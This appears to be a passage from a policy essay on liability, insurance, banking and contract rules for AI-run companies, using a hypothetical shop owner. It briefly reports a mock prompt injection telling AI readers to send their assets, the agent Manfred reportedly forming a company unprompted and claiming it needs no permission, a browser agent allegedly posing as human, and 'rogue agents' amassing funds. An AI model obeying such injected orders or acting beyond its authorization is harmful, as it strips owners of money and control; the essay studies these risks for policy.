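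These results come from an economic model, not from observations of AI-run companies, of which there are hardly any. The argument about splitting seems very solid, because it assumes little more than Shavell's formula and that companies are cheap to create. The argument about developers depends more on how often real failures come from the AI model rather than from the instructions and tools a user adds.

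### Minimum capital

The obvious response to companies with too little money is to require them to have more. In the trucking example, requiring every haulage company to have more than $50 million would work. It would also discourage owners from splitting their companies, because ten companies would need ten times as much. A requirement that scaled with the number of trucks would be easier for small firms to meet, but an owner could satisfy it with ten companies of $5 million each without inspecting any trucks.

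A fixed asset requirement is hard on honest small businesses. Suppose Ana's charger shop has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million fire. The expected harm is $200 a year, which she could easily afford, but a rule based on the worst case would require her to have $2 million. Shavell (2005) finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm for this reason. As the requirement approaches the full harm, each increase excludes more people whose business is worth having and prevents less additional harm.

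Delaware's capital test for AICs counts possible future liabilities, which officials could value in very different ways. They could value the tunnel fire at its average cost of $2 million a year, which would leave the company far below the $50 million at which inspections are worth their cost, or at the full $100 million, which few applicants could meet. The Delaware House of Representatives draft applies the test to each AIC separately, so Zucca's objection about splitting applies in principle. Splitting would be difficult during the trial, because an applicant must file and pay for a separate application for each innovation it wants to test, and the committee could refuse ten applications that looked like one business. A permanent law that let anyone register an AIC would lose this protection.

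The owner's duty to top up the AIC's capital could have a greater effect than the minimum capital requirement. If courts applied that duty to accident claims, the owner's assets would count in Shavell's formula along with the AIC's.

Capital requirements are also less useful when the only possible victims are business customers who understand the risk. Shavell notes that such customers would pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Involuntary creditors, who did not choose to deal with the company, are the ones who need it to hold capital.

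### Compulsory insurance

Insurance suits Ana better. A fair premium for her $2 million risk would be about $200 a year plus the insurer's costs, so she would not need to be rich. But she might not buy it unless she had to. Shavell (1986) describes someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses they could never have paid themselves.

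Many places therefore require car insurance. Massachusetts became the first US state to do so in 1927. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) draws the comparison with AI and argues that requiring developers or users to carry insurance could guarantee victims a minimum of protection. The paper adds that premiums tied to safety standards would reward careful development.

Insurance rewards a company for taking care only if the insurer can check that it does. If the haulage company must insure against the full $100 million and the insurer can check the inspections, the premium is $2 million a year without them and $1 million with them, so the company spends $500,000 on inspections to save $1 million. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way and the company has no reason to inspect. Compulsory insurance can then make accidents more likely, because a company with $60 million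 would have inspected its trucks when uninsured, but with full cover an accident would cost it nothing. Victims would still receive their money, and a business whose profits did not cover the premium would have to close.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers do not know which AI models their customers run, what customers use them for, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. This ought to be fixable, since an AI agent can record what it does more completely than a truck driver can. CSIS proposes licensing independent organizations to verify companies' use of AI, and collecting reports of AI incidents in a national database that insurers could use to set prices. An insurer would also need to know when the model changed, because a test of last month's version may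 be a poor guide to the new one.

For now, many insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead. Older liability policies usually cover losses involving AI simply because they do not mention it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three forms:

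- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the policy for products and completed work.

The last of these could matter to the tenant whose flat burned down. All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly enough to include any trained model that can create text or code. The charger was an ordinary product with a wiring fault, but an AI agent chose the supplier. An insurer could therefore argue that the fire arose out of AI, and Ana's lawyers would reply that it arose out of bad wiring. Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusions cover.

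More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers won't necessarily use the exclusions they are allowed to use. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its own immediately, Tom's Hardware reports.

Some specialists sell cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re guarantees the performance of AI systems, and Armilla covers AI liability provided it can keep assessing the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Leung and colleagues warn that their survey records what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay on a claim. CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so the haulage company could insure at most half of the $100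 million loss from its fire.

Small businesses have fewer options. Testudo, another specialist, aims its policy at medium-sized and large firms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, in Insurance Business, cites a report that found no state-licensed insurer selling a stand-alone policy to replace the AI cover that building contractors lose. If a legislature made insurance compulsory while insurers refused to sell it, Ana would have to stop using her agent or close, however careful she was. A mandate would therefore have to be limited at first to risks that insurers will cover, or come with an insurer of last resort.

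### Making the group pay

Zucca would counter splitting by aggregating liability across entities under common control. If the ten haulage companies with $5 million each had to pay for one another's accidents, the owner would again have $50 million at stake. Splitting the fleet would no longer reduce the owner's accident costs, but the owner's house and savings would remain protected.

This would not burden an honest owner with one company. An owner with several would lose some of the benefit of keeping them separate, because a fire caused by Ana's charger shop could bankrupt her unrelated translation business. Her suppliers would also have to check all her companies before giving credit to any of them. Limiting the rule to involuntary creditors, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed for shareholder liability, would preserve the separation for banks and suppliers. A large enough accident claim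 would still reduce what those banks and suppliers could recover.

Group liability does not help if the whole group is poor, and owners will try to hide the connection between their companies. One person might pay ten people to act as the owners of ten companies on paper. Common control is also hard to define when a single agent runs companies for owners who have never met. A company without an owner may not belong to any group.

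*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes the A-corp, favours ordinary limited liability for it "absent countervailing evidence", because the A-corp most closely resembles corporations and limited liability companies. The low cost of splitting a business into many companies is a good reason to modify this rule for accident victims, even though there is not yet much evidence that owners do this with AI-run companies.

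### Making the developer pay

Group liability does not address a fault that affects a thousand unrelated companies. To cover such faults, Zucca would make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for that harm.

Small users would pay for this through the price of the model. In the example of 1,000 companies that together lose an average of $10 million a year, the developer would need about $10,000 a year from each, and less if it made the model safer. A small company could pay that more easily than it could find $1 million in capital, but careful users would subsidize careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart. The developer might also refuse to serve businesses it considered risky, and a developer that gives its model away could not recover the money through the price. Victims would have to prove that the defect was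 in the model and not in Ana's instructions, which could be expensive when only the developer fully understands the model.

Developers can be judgment-proof too. Lawfare gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, probably more than any AI firm could pay by itself. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance, according to CSIS, and developers' contracts often cap what they owe to customers. The objection is weaker for faulty chargers than for national disasters, because a large developer could still pay for most accidents that would bankrupt a company like Ana's.

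A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would divide the cost of harm beyond what one developer can pay among the leading developers, in proportion to how risky each is. Risk would be estimated from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety as well as its own. However, these measures are crude, and a formula based only on size would do little to reward a developer that spent heavily on safety.

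CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It would be modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, under which reactor operators buy insurance and then share losses above what it covers. A backstop could make insurers more willing to cover small businesses, since they would no longer have to cover the largest losses. But if the government did not charge developers for the protection, taxpayers would bear the part of the loss that now falls on victims, and developers would have no more reason to prevent it than they do now.

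## Banks and bank accounts: liability, supervision and identification

Governments already run a backstop of this kind for banks. Deposit insurance repays customers when a bank fails, and in exchange banks pay premiums and accept close supervision. Before the 1930s, British and American legislators relied more on shareholders. They kept bank shareholders liable for their banks' debts long after granting limited liability to shareholders of most other companies.

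Banks also matter to AI-run companies because a company can hardly trade without a bank account, and a bank must identify the human beings behind a company before opening an account for it.

### Limited liability for British banks

When Parliament introduced limited liability in 1855, it excluded banks. A bank's creditors are mostly depositors, who are too numerous to bargain over terms and seldom know what the bank does with their money. Banks also owe many times what their shareholders have invested, and their main assets are loans, which a dishonest manager can make to friends. Depositors could accept these risks as long as the bank's shareholders were personally liable for its debts.

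Parliament relented in 1858, after several large banks failed in the crisis of 1857. It let banks register with limited liability for everything except the banknotes they issued. Most established banks kept unlimited liability anyway, because they thought it reassured depositors.

The City of Glasgow Bank was one of them. It had lent enormous sums to a handful of firms, and its directors concealed the losses with false balance sheets until it closed on 2 October 1878. Even after losing all its capital, it owed over £5 million more than it could pay. The liquidators demanded £500 from shareholders for every £100 of stock they held. Many could not pay, so the liquidators made a second demand, for £2,250 per £100. Of the 1,819 shareholders, only 254 were still solvent at the end. Trustees who held shares for other people had to pay with their own money. A court in Edinburgh sent the bank's manager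 and six directors to prison.

Unlimited liability worked for the depositors, who got all their money back, but it had not made the bank careful. The shareholders had everything to lose, yet the false accounts gave them no reason to worry until it was too late. Ana would be in a similar position if she were fully liable for her company's debts but saw only the reports her agent wrote.

The Companies Act of 1879 made it easier for banks to change to limited liability and added two safeguards. The first was reserve liability, an amount that shareholders owed only if the bank failed. For example, if a shareholder had paid £20 on a share with a face value of £100, the bank might let its directors ask for another £20 whenever the business needed it and reserve the remaining £60 for depositors and other creditors. The second was a yearly audit for any bank that registered as limited after the act.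 Shareholders elected the auditors, and directors could not be auditors. Most of the unlimited banks converted within a few years.

Reserve liability might suit an AI-run company with one owner. Ana and her creditors would know in advance how much she might have to pay, because the reserve is fixed, unlike the open-ended duty to top up capital in Delaware's draft. Creditors would still depend on her having the money when the company failed, and most of the Glasgow shareholders did not have it when their bank failed.

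### Double liability in American banks

In the 1860s, the United States adopted a simpler rule, called double liability, for national banks, which the federal government charters. If a national bank failed, each shareholder could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Someone with ten $100 shares could owe up to $1,000 more, but never had to cover for other shareholders who did not pay.

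The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, appointed a receiver to take over the failed bank, estimated how much it was short and ordered shareholders to contribute. If a bank with $100,000 of share capital was short by $60,000, the holder of ten $100 shares would get a bill for $600. The receiver could sue anyone who refused to pay. From 1913, people who sold their shares within 60 days before the failure, or who sold knowing that it was coming, remained liable if the buyer did not pay. In a 1992 history of the rule, the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that receivers collected about half of what they demanded.

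States set their own liability rules for the banks they chartered, so the economic historian Richard Grossman could compare states with double liability to states with ordinary limited liability. In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), he found that state-chartered banks with double liability took less risk in normal times, but that the difference disappeared during widespread financial distress.

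Later work is more favourable to the rule. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, by Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, compares about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with ordinary limited liability than among those whose shareholders could lose more than their investment. The result held when the study used national banks, which had the same rules in every state, to account for other differences between states. The two studies reach different conclusions about crises, but both suggest that owners who can lose more than their investment run safer banks at least some of the time.

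Congress abandoned double liability anyway. Thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, and receivers were billing shareholders who had already lost their savings. Double liability had also not stopped depositors from rushing to withdraw their money. In 1933 Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and ended double liability for new national bank shares. Banks could end it for older shares from 1937.

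Deposit insurance, which now covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, largely stopped runs by small depositors, but it also gave them less reason to care whether their bank was reckless. Supervisors therefore had to watch the banks instead. They inspect loans, set minimum capital, forbid some activities, remove managers and close banks in danger of failing. A government fund for the victims of AI-run companies would need supervisors for the same reason. Most AI-run companies would be far too small to justify the expense of a bank examination, so the fund's supervisors would probably have to concentrate on the developers of widely used models.

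Double liability costs less to administer, but by itself it would give creditors little protection if a company has hardly any capital. If Ana invests $500, double liability makes her liable for only another $500. The rule worked for national banks partly because the law also required them to have substantial capital. The act of 1864 set the minimum at $50,000, even in a small town.

### Finding the people behind an account

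The other set of rules concerns a bank's customers. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records that investigators could use and to report large cash transactions. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000. Some customers began splitting their deposits to avoid a report, and in 1986 Congress made that a crime.

Duties to identify customers, usually called know-your-customer rules, developed more slowly. In 1998 bank regulators proposed a general duty for banks to know who their customers were and what transactions to expect from them. They withdrew it the next year after more than 200,000 comments, most of them hostile. Political support for such duties grew after the attacks of September 2001, and the USA PATRIOT Act led to rules that require banks to obtain a new customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for individuals, and to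 check the customer's identity.

A bank could still satisfy those rules by checking that a company existed without learning who owned it. Since May 2018, American banks have also had to identify a company's beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it. They are anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Vantage Bank's *Who's Behind the Business?* explains that if five people own 20% each, none meets the ownership threshold, but the bank still needs the name of someone in charge. Lead Bank's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements* tells applicants owned by another company to trace the ownership through to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings.

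An AI agent cannot be the person in charge under this rule. If Ana owns the company, she can give her own name for both tests, although describing her as running a business that the agent manages is a slight stretch. An AIC owned by another company would also pass, as long as a person ultimately owned it. A company with no owner and no human manager would have nobody to name, so an American bank could not complete the form. President Milei's "non-human corporation" might therefore exist in Argentine law and still be unable to open an account in New York, unless it appointed a human for the purpose.

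That person could be a stand-in who knows nothing about the business. According to *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, from the NCUA, the federal regulator of credit unions, a bank may rely on what a company tells it about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the information. Trusts complicate identification further, and FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces these rules, has had to answer questions about companies owned by trusts, including trusts whose trustee is another company. So the name that know-your-customer rules give investigators to start with is sometimes wrong.

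These rules also have a limited purpose, since Congress wrote them to catch money launderers, tax evaders and terrorists. The tenant whose flat burned down cannot find out who owns the company by calling Ana's bank, although a court may order the bank to hand over its records once the tenant has sued.

### What Meow and Manfred did

On 8 April 2026 Meow, a financial technology company that offers accounts through partner banks, announced what it called the world's first platform on which AI agents could open and manage business accounts. In the announcement, Meow described the agents as acting "on behalf of users", a phrase that many headlines left out.

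In Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), an investor in Meow describes opening an account through an AI agent. The investor typed one instruction into a coding assistant, which read Meow's guide for agents and worked through the application unaided until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve. The agent could then pay bills, issue cards and convert dollars into stablecoins. Archetype says the legal account holder is still a human or a company that has passed the identity checks. The account needed no guarantor because a checking account involves no loan.

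Sources differ on how freely the agents can spend. Meow's announcement says they send and receive payments autonomously. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* cites a trade report that by default they "cannot move money unilaterally" because of transfer limits and human approvals. Both can be true because, according to Archetype, the owner can choose anything from approving each payment to full autonomy.

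Meow now lets agents register the company too. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* is aimed partly at people working alone who want a separate legal entity for each new project. Meow markets this as a convenience, but Zucca worries about companies being multiplied so cheaply. The identity check might be the most useful obstacle left. If Ana opens accounts for ten companies at the same bank, her name should appear on all ten, and the bank could link them more easily than a stranger could.

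The facts about Manfred are less certain. On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, posted on X that its agent Manfred had formed a company without a direct instruction to do so. According to JBizNews, it cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio as evidence. ClawBank also said that Manfred had obtained an employer identification number, which American companies use for tax. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said that "to the company's knowledge" no agent had done this before. Da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that Manfred's own X account also said the agent had an FDIC-insured bank account and did "not need permission to exist".

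Unchained traces the story to a CoinDesk report in May and to ClawBank itself. Anyone can check the registration of a company called Aineko LLC, but ClawBank is the only source for how much of the work the agent, Manfred, did alone and whether anyone prompted it. The reports do not name the company's owner or the person who signed for the account. There was probably at least one such person, because the tax authority requires an applicant for an employer identification number to name an individual as the responsible party, and the bank had to identify someone in charge.

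ClawBank was more open about the human role in its next demonstration. In July it said that two of its agents, each with a company, had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Conder denied that the deal was scripted but told Unchained that the goal he had given the agents was to find another legal entity and "buy or sell something".

Larger firms' product names can suggest that the agent holds the account, but the firms describe the products more carefully. In September 2026 Ant International introduced "Account for Agent". PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that agents can use to move money within set permissions, so the business is the customer.

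### The banks that refuse

Within one week in October 2026, four of the largest American financial firms, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab, said they would not let outside AI agents move money, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's assistant Muse dozens of times a week. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi customers can still let some approved services read their account information. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working out who should be liable for payments that an agent authorizes. JPMorgan mentioned the danger of thousands of "rogue agents".

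The banks also have money at stake. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. An agent that moved its user's idle cash each night to an account that pays more interest would benefit the user but reduce the bank's profit. This makes it hard to know how much of the policy is about safety. JPMorgan is developing its own tool to move customers' cash.

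These restrictions mostly concern consumers who give their passwords to an outside company's agent. They don't necessarily prevent a company from opening an account that its own agent operates with the bank's consent. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks are giving agents access while the biggest ones restrict it.

Regulators have published little that would settle the matter. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to an OCC explanation quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*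 (Pape, 2026) reports that by September state attorneys general were asking Congress to take the opposite approach.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank may classify its uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. The framework is not binding, though banks usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). Its advice is sensible for a bank that uses agents, but less useful for deciding whether to accept a customer run by one, because it covers the bank's own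 systems.

Albu reported that the Federal Reserve declined to comment on the large banks' restrictions, but that regulators privately welcomed them. Officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. More recently, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

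### Freezing, reversing and asking questions

Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails Ana's agent, and the agent pays $8,000 for chargers that do not exist. Whether anyone can recover the money depends on where the agent kept it.

If the money was in Ana's personal account, the bank can freeze what is left and ask her what happened. Federal consumer law normally makes a bank refund electronic payments that the customer did not authorize. It has an exception for payments made by a person the customer gave access to, and it is unclear how that applies to software. The bank would argue that Ana authorized the agent and must accept what it did. Ana would reply that she authorized it to pay suppliers, and the recipient was not one. Lawyers expect such cases to test consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Ana's position would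 be weaker if she used the account mainly for business, because the refund rules cover only accounts held for personal or household purposes.

An account in the company's name has less protection against mistakes. Under the payment rules that American states have adopted for businesses, a company usually bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. An agent with valid credentials will pass most security procedures, even when a fraudster has misled it. FDIC insurance does not cover these losses because it applies only when the bank fails. A company account is still fairly good for outsiders, because the tenant can ask a court to order the bank to pay a judgment from the account, and the bank has Ana's name on file.

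A digital-currency wallet can work without a bank. It consists of a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it send the funds recorded at a certain address. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet", according to a headline in The Block quoted in White's post *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*. The post includes a mock instruction telling any AI that reads it to send White all its assets. Agents can mistake text they read for orders from their owners, and a payment made that way from a wallet would normally be final.

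| | Ana's personal account | Company account operated by an agent | Wallet whose key only the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner of the money | Ana | The company | Ana or her company, if anyone can prove it |
| Who can freeze it | The bank, or a court through the bank | The bank, or a court through the bank | The issuer of some stablecoins; nobody for bitcoin |
| Who can reverse a payment | The bank in some cases, with refund rights for unauthorized consumer payments | The bank in fewer cases; a completed wire is usually final | Nobody, unless the recipient sends the money back |
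| Who can answer questions | Ana and the bank | The beneficial owners and the bank | Whoever set up the agent, if investigators can find them |

The wallet column needs some qualification, because some wallets can be frozen. Companies that issue stablecoins can block particular addresses, and a 2025 US law requires issuers to be able to do so when lawfully ordered. An exchange or other company that controls a customer's key can freeze the wallet much as a bank would freeze an account. The hardest case is a wallet that holds a currency with no issuer and whose key no human has. A judge could order Ana to hand over the money, but she might be unable to comply.

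### Limits on what agents can do with money

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want to keep rogue agents from accumulating money faster than regulators can react. After an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators, they suggested compliance checks before agents can make payments, limits on the kinds of transactions agents can make, and procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. They also want agents to show identification before opening an account. A congressional hearing on 2 September covered AI agents alongside stablecoins (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, 2026).

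Spending limits would have helped Ana, who would gladly have approved payments over $5,000 to new suppliers herself. They do less against an owner who wants to avoid them, because a cap of $10,000 a day on each account becomes $100,000 a day for someone with ten companies. If an owner set up a company mainly to get more deposit insurance, the FDIC does not insure it separately and counts its deposits as the owner's. A cap on agents could likewise apply to the combined spending of all accounts with the same beneficial owner. However, each bank sees only its own accounts, so somebody would have to combine the information from all of them, which would be expensive and intrusive.

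The crime of splitting cash deposits is a less promising model because it depends on the customer's purpose. An agent might learn that smaller payments go through faster and start dividing large ones, even if Ana has never heard of a reporting threshold. A limit that applies regardless of intent would be better.

Freezing accounts is the strongest of these proposals, because it works on software as well as on people. An agent that cannot pay for computing power will soon stop running, unless somebody else pays. But a freeze would help only if investigators found all the agent's accounts before it moved the money. A freeze also stops a company that may have done nothing wrong from paying its workers and suppliers. Banks make mistakes about human customers too, and Ana would need a quick way to show that her agent had not gone rogue.

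Limits could also help keep banks stable. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day, and most of them were people reading the news and messaging one another. If thousands of companies used the same model to manage their cash, their agents might all react to a rumour within seconds. Deposit insurance would deter few of them from withdrawing, since an agent often manages more of a company's money than the $250,000 that is insured. A short delay on very large withdrawals by agents might therefore be worthwhile, even though it would also help banks keep cheap deposits.

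The main difficulty, which Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge, is that if banks are too strict, agents may turn to cryptocurrency, where there are fewer identity checks and payments are hard to reverse. They consider wider know-your-customer rules burdensome and hard to enforce evenly, and suggest that developers could instead train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it.

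That would be cheap, and it might well stop an agent that drifted into cryptocurrency on its own. It would not stop an owner who told the agent to use cryptocurrency, or one who retrained a freely available model. Those owners would still have to spend the money somewhere. American exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars must identify their customers, so a limit at those exchanges would restrict an agent that needed to pay rent or wages, but not one that needed only computing power and could find a supplier that accepted cryptocurrency. Data centre operators may therefore need to know their customers almost as much as banks do.

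## Contracts and harms: who answers when an agent acts

Freezing an account stops payments, but someone still has to decide whether the company owes the money. Suppose Ana tells her company's AI purchasing agent to buy 1,000 chargers, and it orders 10,000 at $4 each. The supplier delivers them with a bill for $40,000, and Ana wants to return 9,000.

### How a company makes a contract

A company makes contracts through agents, in the legal sense of people who act for a principal. Whether an agent's order binds the company depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority is permission the company gave, either expressly or by giving someone a job that normally includes buying things. Apparent authority exists when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe it gave permission.

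A human buyer who made the same mistake would have had actual authority to order only 1,000 chargers. The company would still owe for all 10,000 if it had called him its purchasing manager, had always paid for his orders and had never told the supplier of a limit. That seems fair, since the supplier could not see Ana's private instruction and Ana could have told the supplier about it.

If the company had done nothing to suggest that the buyer had such authority, the order would bind it only if Ana approved it afterwards, which she might do simply by putting the extra chargers on sale. If she did not, a supplier who had believed the buyer could usually claim against him personally, because someone who acts for another implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay such a claim.

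The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that, for AI agents, these rules raise practical questions about what permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave the software, and how it presented the software's authority to outsiders. Ana's best evidence would therefore be a purchase limit that the supplier had seen.

Ana can authorize the agent to act for her, but she may not be able to give it access to other people's systems. Baker McKenzie describes a large online marketplace's lawsuit against the developer of an AI browser agent. The agent used customers' accounts and allegedly disguised itself as a human visitor. For now, a US court has rejected the argument that the agent automatically had the same right of access as the customers it served. The court's order against the agent is on hold during an appeal.

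The amount in dispute is usually much less than the bill. If Ana refuses the extra 9,000 chargers and the supplier can resell them at $3.50, it loses 50 cents on each, or $4,500, and a court would award roughly that. If the agent had ordered chargers with Ana's logo on them, the loss could be close to $36,000.

### Trading with the peculium

Roman law had to decide who paid when the trader was not a legal person. Enslaved people ran shops, workshops and even banks, but they could not own property or be sued in the ordinary way. An owner could let an enslaved person manage a fund, called the peculium, which in law still belonged to the owner. How much a creditor could recover from the owner depended on what the owner had authorized:

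- An owner who had merely granted a peculium was liable up to its value, after deducting anything the enslaved person owed the owner.
- An owner who knew that the enslaved person was trading with the fund lost that priority and had to share the trading assets with the other creditors in proportion to their claims.
- An owner who had authorized the particular deal, or had put the enslaved person in charge of a business that ran up the debt, was liable in full.

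Suppose Ana were the owner and had given her agent a fund of $10,000. If she had done nothing more, the supplier could recover at most $10,000. If she had put the agent in charge of buying stock, she would owe the whole $40,000. A Roman owner could avoid this liability by posting a notice that warned people not to deal with the manager, but the notice had to be easy to see and in a language local people could read.

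The Roman cap applied only while the owner was not closely involved in the business. Limited liability would protect Ana even if she told the agent exactly what to buy. A legislature that wanted partial protection could follow the Roman approach and make owners more liable the more they were involved, but this would also give them a reason to supervise less.

Chesterman notes that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have used the peculium of Roman slave law as a model for AI systems, and that Pagallo called it a "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman replies that legislatures can already create such a structure if they want one, and that this long-abandoned law is a poor argument for doing so.

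The Roman parallel is also limited because the trader was a human being, who might hope to buy freedom with the fund and whom the owner could punish brutally. Software has no such hopes or fears, so the parallel is little guide to whether a capped fund would make an AI agent trade carefully. It is more useful as an example of how to divide losses between an owner and the people who dealt with the trader.

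### Contracts that no human read

American legislators accepted contracts made by machines well before there were AI agents. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only where the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

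Ana therefore cannot escape the order merely because no human looked at it. She would have to argue that it was not her company's order. Chesterman thinks existing law already settles this by treating an algorithm as an extension of its user, who is bound by it much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen. But an agent, unlike a pen, picks suppliers, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz's objection that vague instructions to an algorithm may not show enough intent to support a contractual promise.

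Scholz's objection is probably weaker than it looks for ordinary purchases. Courts mostly go by what a party appeared to agree to, and a company that connects its agent to a supplier's ordering system appears to agree to the orders the agent sends. The comparison with a pen fails when the supplier has been told of a limit on the agent's authority. If the supplier had been told that orders above 2,000 needed Ana's approval, she could reject the order for 10,000 under agency law, but a strict version of the tool theory would still hold her to it.

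The United Nations has tried to settle such questions with a model law, which countries can adopt as they like. The UN's trade law commission published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) after the General Assembly recommended it in December 2024. Under the model law, the parties can agree in advance on how to decide who is responsible for placing an automated order. If they haven't, the order counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, all of which point to Ana's company.

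Under an optional article, the supplier could not rely on the order if Ana's company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A supplier that had filled twenty orders for 1,000 chargers might well have to call the company before shipping 10,000, but would have no reason to if the company were a new customer.

The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn more about AI agents. If everyone knows that agents sometimes add a zero, Ana could reasonably have expected hers to do it. The article would then protect her least against the most common mistakes, though she could also prevent those most easily by setting a purchase limit.

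Companies need not wait for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, drafted clauses that businesses could put in their contracts with one another. The draft is a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

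- an action outside the limits or purposes set in the contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected
- an action that departs from the limits or objectives its user set in accordance with the contract.

If the contract sets a maximum of 20,000 chargers per order, Ana's order is within the first definition's limits. Under the third definition, it could count as unexpected because she had told the agent to buy 1,000, even if the supplier never saw that instruction. The third definition is therefore risky for suppliers who can't see the customer's settings. The first definition is the easiest to apply, because both sides know the limit and software can check it before accepting an order.

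### Whose knowledge counts

A buyer can sometimes escape a contract by showing that it made a serious mistake about the terms and that the seller knew. This rule is hard to apply when the seller's software accepted the order and no person was watching. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned two trading programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did most of the trading that kept its market liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its own trading program, which could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing normal orders. As offers became scarce, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as at risk of not repaying it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

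The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price when the market was nearly empty. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set that price at 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

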